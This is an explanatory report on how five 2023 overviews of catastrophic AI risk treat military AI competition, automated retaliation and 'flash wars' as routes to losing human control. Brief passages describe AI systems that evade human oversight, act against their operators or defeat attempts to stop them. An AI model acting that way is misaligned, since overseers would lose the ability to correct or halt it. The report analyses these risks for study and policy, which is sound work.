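# Military AI Competition as a Route to Losing Human Control in the 2023 Overviews of Catastrophic AI Risk

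## What were the 2023 overviews, and what did they mean by losing control to military AI?

In 2023 several groups of researchers and one government published surveys of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. All of them discuss armed forces, though at very different lengths. The military argument is roughly that states that fear one another adopt AI for its speed. Once one side's machines are fast, human decisions on the other side start to look like delays, so commanders hand more and more of them to machines, perhaps eventually including the decision to retaliate. A false alarm could then start a war that nobody chose or has time to stop.

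The surveys came out close together because AI had just improved faster than most specialists expected. According to the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI*, the pace had surprised both forecasters and machine-learning researchers. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored around the human median on calculus questions, only months after GPT-3.5 had scored below most people.

The worry became public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of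 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up the discussion.

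The statement was too brief to explain how AI might kill everyone. It mentioned AI alongside nuclear war but did not claim that one could lead to the other. The longer documents from that year describe mechanisms.

### The five documents

In this report, "the 2023 overviews" refers to five texts. In March, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. In June, he and two colleagues there published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023; the Overview), which covered a much wider range of dangers and gave the danger from military AI its fullest treatment. Nearly identical footnotes in the two papers explain that the text is for a wide audience, whereas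 the authors normally write for empirical AI researchers. Both papers argue using analogies, history and invented stories, and report no experiments of their own.

Also in June, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted what they called societal-scale risks by who is accountable for the harm. They borrowed from the fault trees that safety engineers use, and wrote for people who look for technical and policy remedies together. In August, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) published *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter for scholars of global catastrophe in an introductory volume on existential risk studies. It is the only one of the five texts that deals with armed forces throughout. Last, on 25 October, the UK government published its discussion paper to inform delegates at its AI Safety Summit the following month, cautioning that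 the paper did not represent government policy.

These five judgements are not independent. Hendrycks wrote one and co-wrote another, and the Overview's pages on evolution draw heavily on the March paper. Stuart Russell and Bengio both signed the May statement. TASRA opens with that statement, and Bengio later sat on the panel that reviewed the British paper. Maas and colleagues draw on a different literature, mostly about nuclear weapons, and are noticeably less worried about some of the dangers, so their agreement on a point probably counts for more.

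### What counts as a catastrophe, and why nuclear weapons keep coming up

Hendrycks and colleagues define a catastrophic risk as one with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. Existential risks are a narrower category of catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Maas and colleagues set a numerical threshold, because a weapon can be appalling without causing a global catastrophe. Their threshold is at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world, though they admit that any such line is contestable. An influential earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković put ten thousand deaths below the threshold and ten million above it, but did not classify the numbers in between.

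Maas and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths shapes their conclusion about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The popular fear is of swarms of these weapons. They concluded that such swarms could perhaps do as much damage to a city as the Hiroshima bomb did, but that in the near term nobody was likely to build and deliver enough of them to kill more than a million people. Part of their case relies on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over ten years. The forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and is the part of their reasoning most likely to be out of date. Their comparison with nuclear weapons does not depend on it. By one estimate they cite, the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the countries under attack.

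So they placed the greater danger in using AI in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to order or withhold a nuclear strike. These include satellites and early-warning radars, command centres and the links between them, the analysts who interpret a warning, the leaders who decide, the crews who carry out the order, and whatever prevents an unauthorised launch. AI could be used in any of these parts, and even a system that only filters radar data for a human analyst affects what the leader hears. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, written for an annual survey of global catastrophic risks, still called the integration of AI into these systems the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

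An arms race might drive states to such a point even if none of them wants to reach it. In an arms race, each rival builds up its weapons because the other does. The cause is often what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues take the Cold War as their model, when each superpower saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival and kept building for fear of falling behind. With AI, rivals can compete over how much they let the machines decide as well as over how many machines they own.

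### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe how much the machines decide by whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A ship's missile defence illustrates all three positions.

Most large modern warships carry a close-in weapon system, a gun or missile launcher that shoots at threats at short range. The most common is the Phalanx, an American rapid-fire gun with its own radar. In manual mode, the system detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and recommends firing. The sailor who operates it is in the loop because the gun does not fire unless the sailor fires it.

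When many missiles arrive at once, an operator can switch the gun to automatic, as a speaker explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The program then picks the targets, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The crew are "on the loop", meaning they watch and can shut it off.

In the last position, people are out of the loop, with nobody left to supervise or stop the system. Navies do not operate this way, but Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, described a hypothetical case in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*. A crew would set Aegis, the larger combat system that ties a ship's defences together, to fully automatic, turn the ship toward enemy territory and get off. Scharre's point was that this differs enormously in risk from the supervised defence that navies already have, even though the equipment is the same.

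The loop therefore describes human command over the machine and has little to do with how intelligent the machine is. Just Security, a forum on law and security, separates the two meanings of "autonomy" for this reason. The Phalanx, for example, runs on old, deterministic programming but can fire without anyone's approval.

The middle position is also less secure than it sounds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes a defence against threats seconds from impact that responds automatically, faster than humans can react. A sailor who is allowed to veto any shot will often have no time to do so, so in practice the crew control only whether the gun is on. Requiring manual fire would not solve this, because it would not work for the Phalanx, according to Third Way's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*. Human supervision also doesn't guarantee a good decision.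 In 1988, a human-supervised Aegis ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner.

International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the March 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon reserves the term for weapons with people out of the loop and puts supervised systems in a separate class. It would therefore class a Phalanx with its crew at hand as supervised, whereas Maas and colleagues call guns of this kind fully autonomous and count dozens of countries that have used them for years. Claims about whether autonomous weapons "already exist" often depend on the definition.

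American rules do not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief that Horowitz (2025) corrects in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the officials who apply it treat "appropriate" as flexible.

### Three ways to lose control

The term "loss of control" is even less precise. The UK government paper named two possible contributors. People may hand important decisions to AI systems and find it increasingly difficult to take them back, or the systems may actively seek influence and reduce human control. A military setting adds a possibility between these two, that events move too fast for the people in charge to keep up.

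Ceding control means handing decisions to AI systems, by choice or under pressure, until people can no longer make or reverse those decisions. Armies delegate all the time, and they keep control as long as they can take the decisions back. A ship's captain who sets a gun to automatic can return it to manual if the crew knows how to work it by hand. But if the navy no longer trains anyone to do so, and the enemy now fires missiles that no human crew could stop, the captain has only a formal right to switch back. Hendrycks describes a civilian version in which overseers check an AI system's output carefully at first, months or years go by without a correction, and someone then removes the check for the sake of efficiency, without anybody having decided to give up control as such.

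Speed is a different problem. Suppose two hostile fleets use automated retaliation, in which a system that detects an attack fires back at the attacker without waiting for a human decision. If the first fleet's radar falsely detects a missile, its system fires, and the second fleet's system detects a real attack and fires back. Both admirals learn of the battle only once it is well under way. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a spiral a flash war. It can happen even if the admirals keep full authority and a working off switch, delegate only defence, and have machines that do exactly what their designers intended.

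In the remaining sense, familiar from films and much AI safety research, losing control means that an AI system works against the people who are supposed to direct it. The Overview discusses this separately, under rogue AIs. The head of MI5, Britain's Security Service, also had this in mind in October 2025 when he spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", in a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library. In 2023 the prospect looked remote to many. A summary of a roundtable on the subject in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) described the AI systems of the day as relatively easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan.

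The military argument of 2023 is mainly about delegation and speed. The Overview's military pages discuss AI resisting human control only briefly, chiefly in a hypothetical about leaders who accept some chance of losing control of superhuman weapons because they expect to lose a war without them. Delegation and resistance are connected, however. The UK government paper observed that a system trying to reduce human control would be a catastrophic danger only if it had, or could gain, control over something like military or financial systems, and that this would be easier if people had already handed over a good deal of control.

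Still, it helps to separate these ways of losing control because they call for different evidence. Whether an advanced AI system would resist its operators is a technical question about what goals such systems develop, and experts disagreed sharply about it in 2023. Delegation and speed can be assessed without answering that question, by looking at what commanders have handed over, whether they could take it back, and how much time a person would have to recognize a false alarm.

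## What did the fullest 2023 account say about military AI?

The military chapter of the Overview is only about four pages long, with four parts on autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, automated warfare, and leaders who would risk extinction rather than lose a war. It ends with a short story about a war that starts by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues call autonomous weapons a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophes caused by misuse, accidents, loss of control or a greater likelihood of war, though not necessarily a catastrophe in themselves.

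The chapter makes some claims about ceding control and others about war becoming more likely or more destructive. The claims about war would hold even if people kept making every decision.

| Part of the chapter | People cede control | War becomes likelier or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Armies start to let machines decide whom to kill | Better weapons destroy more in less time; attackers risk fewer of their own soldiers |
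| Cyberwarfare | No such claim, though hackers could hijack AI weapons | Attacks can wreck power grids; victims may hit back at the wrong country |
| Automated warfare | Combat outpaces human judgement; automated retaliation turns an error into a war | Commanders can blame machines for war crimes; states misjudge a shifting balance of power |
| Risking extinction over defeat | Leaders accept some chance of losing control of their weapons because they fear defeat more | Every side arms and none becomes safer |

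The claims in the right-hand column require less of AI. Remote-controlled drones already keep the attacker's pilots out of danger, and human hackers already hide their tracks, so the question for these claims is how much AI would add.

### The evidence on autonomous weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues begin by arguing that weapons able to pick their own targets may become vastly superior to human fighters, citing a simulated dogfight. They also argue that armies are already moving toward letting machines make life-or-death decisions, citing reports from Libya and Gaza.

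The dogfight took place in August 2020, in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other teams' programs and then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "experienced F-16 pilots," but the DARPA article they cite mentions only one.

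The conditions also favoured the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* explained that the fights allowed only guns, and that the pilot had habits from training rules the software did not have, such as a ban on passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. The software also had complete information about both aircraft's positions, which it would not have against a real enemy. The pilot lasted longer in each round as he learned the software's methods, but he never scored a hit. The programme's manager expected even a finished system to take about ten years to reach a combat fighter.

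Most of those caveats have since weakened. In September 2023 an AI system flew a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A with a safety pilot on board, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The AI still received its opponent's position over a data link, and the Air Force would not reveal who won, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported that by August 2026 the X-62 was using infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept another jet. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes AI agents flying the Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, in trials of beyond-visual-range combat.

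So the prediction about skill has held up well, but skill is different from authority. When an AI agent began flying a converted standard F-16 in July 2026, DARPA (2026) described the tests as having a human on the loop. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* that an uncrewed American fighter fired a live air-to-air missile at about the same time, but a launch does not by itself show who decided to fire.

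The Libyan case is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the first battlefield use of fully autonomous drones was "likely" in Libya in March 2020, when a drone operating without human oversight "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The latter phrase comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, but the panel was less specific about which weapons were used. It attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or" to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. This describes what the weapons could do, but doesn't establish whether any Kargu-2 attacked without an operator or hit anyone.

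The date is also uncertain. The Libyan prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March, but the panel gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2 in its list of embargo violations.

The manufacturer, STM, responded that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. The ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023) pointed out that STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* stressed that an autonomous drone looks just like any other, so witnesses could hardly have determined whether this one was acting autonomously.

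Specialists also disagreed about whether the drones used AI to find targets. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints a news article in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the UN report "heavily implies" that they did. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, thought nobody could know. Whittlestone and Clarke's earlier survey, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), was more cautious than the Overview, claiming only that such weapons "may recently have been used" in combat, which is still about as much as the public evidence supports.

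Under a broad definition, Libya may not have been a "first". In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that circles for up to nine hours and dives at any air-defence radar it detects.

The evidence for the Israeli swarm is even thinner. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a single 2021 article, by David Hambling, for the claim that the Israel Defense Forces used the world's first AI-guided swarm of armed drones in combat that May. They do not report who chose the targets. Drones in a swarm can coordinate with one another while a person approves every attack, so the case is weak support for a claim about delegating life-or-death decisions. Coordination has improved since then. Karaiosifidis (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, reported that two uncrewed American fighters flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under AI control in a test in Nevada on 26 October 2026.

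Rešlová also reprints an August 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that is probably a better guide to what armies were doing at the time. The committee said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain kinds of military object, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close human supervision. It also saw military interest in relaxing all of these limits.

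### Why war might become likelier or worse

The simplest argument in this group is that better weapons destroy more in less time. They may also be more precise. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, observed in a 2013 report that a frightened soldier may shoot at an unknown person immediately, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. Which effect is larger presumably depends on what commanders want the weapons for.

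The argument about casualties is more developed. Public support for a war tends to fall as it drags on and soldiers die, which makes leaders more reluctant to start one. That restraint weakens if machines do the fighting. Remote-controlled drones already have this effect, but they need human operators and a radio link that the enemy can jam, which limits how many a country can use. Autonomous weapons would need neither, so a government could fight a much larger war without, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, the prospect of body bags returning home.

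An attacker has more to lose than its soldiers, which weakens this argument. The victim can strike back at the attacker's cities, and between nuclear powers that threat has probably restrained leaders more than the fear of losing infantry. Uncrewed aircraft might also calm a crisis, since a government has less to avenge when the enemy shoots one down. The argument is most convincing when a strong state attacks a weak one. Such wars would rarely cause the million deaths that Maas and colleagues set as the threshold for a global catastrophe, unless outside powers joined in.

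Libya gives the argument some support, because technology that spared soldiers did not keep the war there small. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described a low-intensity war in which both sides had prioritised avoiding casualties, until Turkish drones, air defences and jamming equipment helped one side drive the other out of the west of the country. Fighter jets and Russian-operated air defences then arrived to support the losing side, which led to a standoff. But the panel gave much of the credit to "remote air technology" and good intelligence, so the effect hardly depended on autonomy.

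Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could help cyberattackers find more weaknesses, run many attacks in parallel and damage the systems civilians depend on. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. The authors concede that AI might help defenders as much as attackers. Their more distinctive worry is that victims will not know who attacked them. States rarely attack one another's infrastructure because they expect a military response. If AI helps them hide their role, they have less reason to expect one, and attacks become more tempting. A victim might also retaliate against an uninvolved country and bring it into the conflict.

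These two effects work against each other. A government that cannot tell who attacked it has a reason not to retaliate, and it will hit the wrong country only if it is both confident and mistaken. It can usually wait, because a power cut does not destroy its armed forces. The claim that such attacks bring a full military response also looks too strong. Ukraine did not launch one after the 2015 blackout, even though the culprit was clear enough for Hendrycks and colleagues to name. The argument is more convincing during a crisis. A government that already expects an attack from a particular rival will tend to blame that rival for any blackout, and a third party that wanted a war could exploit this.

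According to the part on automated warfare, commanders have less reason to fear prosecution for war crimes if they can blame a software failure. Commanders can sometimes gain an advantage by ignoring the laws of war, for instance by making no effort to spare civilians, and the chance of prosecution deters some of them.

Heyns had described this "accountability gap" ten years earlier, in the report that Rešlová excerpts. Commanders answer for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did nothing. Heyns questioned whether officers would understand a weapon's programming well enough for a court to hold them liable. But he also listed remedies: states could assign responsibility before using such a weapon, split it among several people, or rely more on state liability. So the gap comes partly from current law, and governments could narrow it.

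They would still have to establish the facts, and the confusion over Libya suggests this could be hard. If outsiders cannot tell whether a drone chose its own target, an officer can blame the software for a human decision, and an army can claim human control where there was none. An officer whom the state had named in advance would have to answer for the launch in either case. But this argument is about how brutally armies fight, and it gives little reason to expect a war to start or spread.

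The argument about miscalculation is that a government could misread how a new weapon shifts the balance of power and start a war it wrongly expects to win. Rich states have more money for new weapons but are not always the quickest to learn how to use them. A major innovation may therefore strengthen an existing superpower or help a smaller, more adaptable rival overtake it, and other governments may not be able to tell which is happening. Nobody has yet fought a largely automated war, so governments have no past cases to check their expectations against.

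However, uncertainty alone does not favour war, because leaders who cannot estimate their odds may well decide not to risk one. The danger arises when two governments are both confident of winning, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason to expect AI to produce overconfidence more often than doubt. In the same part of the chapter, they say that AI helps commanders make sense of a crowded battlefield, which ought to reduce mistakes.

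Whittlestone and Clarke described how AI could lead to nuclear war without anyone making a mistake. AI that sifts surveillance data could make hidden nuclear launch sites easier to find and destroy. A country that could no longer count on its weapons surviving a first strike would have a reason to use them early.

The last part of the chapter returns to the loss of human control and describes leaders who would rather risk extinction than defeat. Their rivals reason the same way, so all of them arm and nobody gains much. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who warned that deterrence can reduce attacks but does nothing about accidents.

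### The "Automated Warfare" story

Hendrycks and colleagues then imagine how a war could start by accident. In their story, officials give AI systems intelligence about their opponents' weapons and strategies and ask for the most promising plan. The systems reliably make better decisions than people do, so the officials give them more influence, while international tensions rise. The officials are still in charge at this stage, and they have a sensible reason to defer to the systems, since the advice works. To stop at this point, they would have had to recognize that a good record in planning is weak evidence of how a system will behave when a sensor fails during a crisis.

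Then a new technology makes attacks faster and stealthier. Military leaders worry that an enemy could cripple them before they could respond, so they reluctantly give the machines more control over retaliation. Because they act out of fear of a first strike, the natural remedy is a force that would survive one. A country with missile submarines at sea could lose its radars and still retaliate hours later, so it would have much less need to respond in seconds. The story includes no such force, which is a serious omission if its countries have nuclear weapons.

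After years of insisting on a human in the loop for major decisions, the leaders now gradually remove people from the chain of command, as do their rivals. They know that a malfunction could escalate and would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust the others to hold back. Because no government can solve this alone, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend international agreements with robust verification, and want every nuclear state to make clear that a human will always decide whether to launch. Verification would be difficult because, while inspectors can count missiles, the difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that does not may lie entirely in its software. Kallenborn made this point about the Kargu-2 in the article that Rešlová reprints.

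One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and instantly strikes back. Nobody decides to launch the strike at that moment, because the leaders have already given the system the authority to fire. Fairly modest safeguards could have prevented the war. The designers could have required confirmation from a second, independent sensor, or allowed the system to shoot down incoming missiles but not to attack the other country.

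The other side's machines retaliate, and a flash war follows. People on both sides struggle to find the cause because they cannot see how the AI systems reach their decisions, and the war is over by the time they understand how it began. Once it had started, only something that halted both sides at once would have helped. A stock exchange can suspend trading when automated selling gets out of control, but Whittlestone and Clarke noted that war has no overarching authority to enforce a failsafe. Elsewhere in the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international off-switch for AI systems, mainly in case the systems turn against people, but countries already exchanging fire would have to trust one another to use it.

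In the story, one system malfunctions and the others do what their owners built them to do. No AI has aims of its own, which makes the story more plausible than one about a machine that rebels, but it is still simpler than a real arms race would be. The first malfunction leads to disaster. In practice, smaller failures would probably come earlier, and a near miss might frighten both sides into restoring human approval. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't say how many people die or whether the weapons are nuclear. With conventional weapons, the same chain of errors might produce a few terrible hours of fighting and then a ceasefire.

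## Did the overviews treat it as racing, misuse or loss of control?

The 2023 overviews did not agree on whether a war between automated militaries counts as racing, misuse or loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues treated such a war as the result of a race. Critch and Russell had a category for states that turn AI into a weapon, which is closer to misuse. The UK government had no separate heading for war and came closest to discussing it under loss of control. Maas and colleagues organized their overview by type of weapon, so they hardly needed to choose among the three.

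Critch and Russell think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every disaster without teaching anyone anything. In the military case, how useful a label such as racing or misuse is depends mostly on whom it leads people to blame and what it leads them to fix.

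The false alarm in the "Automated Warfare" story is a convenient test case. Two states with automated retaliation go to war because one state's sensors wrongly indicated an attack.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Before 2023, people who worried about AI commonly divided its dangers into accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short Lawfare essay, added a third category, structure. A structural risk comes from the incentives and setting in which people operate, so it can exist without malice or a single fault.

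In the test case, two governments had connected weapons to sensors with no person in between because they feared each other, had little warning time and thought a human would be too slow. The false alarm was an accident, and nobody misused anything that day, but classifying the case as either accident or misuse would leave out those reasons.

Any harm can be attributed to "structure", since every accident and every crime has a background. The term is probably worth using only when changing the setting would prevent the harm more reliably than repairing the machine or restraining a person. The case of the two armies seems to meet that condition, because even if engineers repaired the faulty sensor, a fault somewhere else could start the same war a year later.

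The essay influenced two of the 2023 overviews. Critch and Russell cite it for the idea that automated processes can harm society even when no one in particular is responsible for them. Maas and colleagues cite it on nuclear weapons. If AI makes a state doubt that its nuclear forces are secure, the state may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This danger can arise without a malfunction or automated retaliation, so it is a purer example of structural risk than the false alarm.

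Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used another label, "weaponization", for the military danger in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A year later, they and Woodside moved it to "AI race". The change shifts attention from the weapon and which uses of AI a government should forbid to why governments would want such weapons even if they understood the danger.

### Why the Overview calls it a race

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause. Malicious use is an intentional cause, the AI race an environmental or structural one, organizational risks an accidental one, and rogue AIs an internal one, because the problem lies in the AI itself. They cite an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for these four kinds of cause. They use "race" to mean competitive pressures that could drive people to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest".

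Given those four categories, it is fairly easy to see why war did not go under malicious use. That chapter begins with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and covers individuals or small groups who want to cause a disaster, as well as governments or companies that use AI to entrench their own power. A state that automates its defences because it fears a neighbour is doing neither. Rogue AI does not fit either, because the machines in the test case carry out their instructions.

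Organizational risk is a stronger alternative category. In their chapter on it, Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. They conclude that organisations should concentrate on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes, which the two armies failed to do. Either army could adopt all of the chapter's remedies without the other's consent, including a stronger safety culture, internal and external audits, and several layers of defence.

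The same chapter contains evidence that the racing label can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low, citing the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters. They add the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, in which spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility and killed at least 66 people. Investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

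Sverdlovsk is a strange example, however, because a Soviet military laboratory that handled anthrax during the Cold War presumably existed because of rivalry with the West. Competition would explain why the spores were there, and bad maintenance would explain why they got out. The false alarm also involved both rivalry and an accident, so a scheme that puts each disaster in only one category has to leave out one of the two.

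Hendrycks and colleagues categorize racing and loss of control separately but describe a scenario that involves both. In their closing discussion of how the risks connect, a military race makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so a later loss of control would be deadlier and perhaps existential.

Still, the overviews give racing the most weight. They say that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason is that competitors could not agree to end their AI races. They attach no probabilities to this judgement. It covers corporate and military races together, so it doesn't imply that a flash war is the most likely way for humanity to end.

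Their remedies also cover both kinds of race, and most of them suit companies better than armies. They recommend safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination and, eventually, public control of general-purpose AI. Public control might take the form of a joint international project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A regulator can keep a company's unsafe product off the market, but no regulator has authority over two nuclear powers. The test case would therefore depend mainly on human oversight and international coordination, and each state would want to know that the other was complying.

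### State weaponization or diffusion of responsibility

Critch and Russell sort harms into categories by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first is whether a unified group, "such as a company, military, or social movement", is primarily accountable for it. If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If so, they ask whether the group expected a major impact on society, whether it expected substantial risk, whether it intended the AI to harm anyone, and finally whether it acted for a state.

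Each army in the test case is a unified group, and its leaders know that automated retaliation has major consequences and is dangerous. They also intend harm, because a retaliation system is meant to hurt an attacker. Since they act for a state, the case falls under Type 6, state weaponization.

Small changes in the facts would change the case's type. If the designers built a missile shield only to intercept incoming missiles and believed it was safe, but it set off a war, the case would be Type 3, an impact "worse than expected". If they meant no harm but foresaw the danger and went ahead anyway, it would be Type 4, willful indifference. The type therefore depends heavily on what officials believed, which outsiders may never learn.

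The discussion of Type 6 is short and does not mention false alarms or automated retaliation. Critch and Russell consider the hope that drones might settle wars by fighting one another without casualties, but reply that the same technology is not far from machines that kill people en masse. They suggest, while admitting it may be a long shot, that computer scientists could go beyond refusing to build such weapons and use AI to reduce the incentives for war, by helping states agree on treaties or share control of powerful systems.

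They propose starting with a game. Bob has the controller for a video game but does not know its goal. Alice, on the other side of the world, knows the goal but has no controller. She can write her own message to Bob, which loses points, or pick one from a list drafted by an AI assistant, which does not. The assistant does well if Bob scores highly and Alice spends little effort. In a harder version, both players have goals of their own, and the assistant can propose a contract that takes effect if both accept.

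Critch and Russell warn that a mediator may be able to close a deal that looks good to both sides only because they hold different beliefs, as with a bet, and that one side will later regret it. They also tell a story in which governments use mediation software to negotiate. The software settles their immediate disputes but makes their agreements so complicated that the governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars gradually become more frequent. Critch and Russell classify this story as Type 3, a category unrelated to weapons, even though it involves war.

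Mediation might have eased the hostility between the two states years before the false alarm, but it could do little in the seconds afterward. Type 1 is more useful for explaining those seconds, although Critch and Russell illustrate it with the stock market. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and produced a collapse that no firm had planned. Similarly, each state designed its own retaliation system, but nobody designed how the two systems would interact.

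Whether the war counts as Type 1 or Type 6 therefore depends on how one defines "the technology". A single state is accountable if the technology is one army's system, but no unified group created it if it is the pair of systems exchanging fire. The questions assign every case a type, but they do not determine how to describe the case.

Type 1 also contains TASRA's closest match to the racing argument. Critch and Russell imagine companies that automate their management because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with one another. Control passes gradually from people to machines, and humanity can't agree on when to slow down. The Overview makes a very similar argument about armies, whereas TASRA applies it to commerce and treats war separately.

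The remedies for Type 1 would be hard to apply to armed forces. Critch and Russell want norms for how automated systems behave toward one another, and institutions that monitor computing and communications worldwide for harmful patterns that no single company could notice. Companies might accept such supervision if the law required it, but armed forces would be reluctant to let anyone monitor their warning systems, since an enemy could use the same information to plan an attack.

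Critch and Russell also criticise Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which the Overview cites for its four causes. They object that it assumes the creators of an AI system share one intention, whereas several systems with different makers may have no common intention. A flash war is a good example. The objection applies less to the Overview itself, because its "AI race" category covers outcomes that none of the competitors wants.

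### The British paper and loss of control

The UK government limited its discussion paper to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It left out powerful narrow systems, which can do only a small range of tasks. Many autonomous military systems are narrow, so the paper would not cover a ship's automatic gun, a drone that homes in on radar signals or a program that sorts missile warnings. It would cover the test case only if one of the armies had put a general-purpose model in its chain of command.

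The UK government's overview grouped individual risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its misuse section covers "bad actors" who might use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation, or biological and chemical weapons, but does not discuss what a state's own armed forces might do with AI in a war.

The UK government mentioned geopolitical pressure only briefly, in its discussion of loss of control. It wrote that people may increasingly hand over important decisions "due to economic and geopolitical incentives", then explained the economic incentives but gave no example of the geopolitical ones. Its examples of harmful systems that people continue to rely on are recommendation algorithms and medical software. It also warned that as production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control will become more expensive.

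The UK government's paper treats racing as a background condition that could worsen several risks. It describes a possible "race to the bottom", in which AI developers hurry and underinvest in safety. It also mentions collective action problems among countries, but it mainly discusses companies.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) gives states more attention. It was published the same day and draws on consultations with more than 50 experts. It treats the level of international cooperation as a major uncertainty and describes five scenarios for 2030, none of which centres on automated armies. In one, countries race to develop AI before their adversaries do, but the scenario is mainly about lost jobs. In another, AI improves cyberweapons, and incidents escalate into conflicts between blocs of countries.

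Annex A contains most of the pieces of the military argument. Like the main paper, it treats a model's control over systems such as weapons as a condition for catastrophe. The UK government adds that the model would also have to defeat attempts to stop it, and that it might do harm indirectly, for instance by causing a conflict. One proposed route is overreliance, in which people give AI more control over critical systems until they depend on it irreversibly. A separate list of likely future risks includes unintended outcomes when AI systems interact. Together, these two risks would come close to a flash war, but Annex A never combines them or applies them to armed forces.

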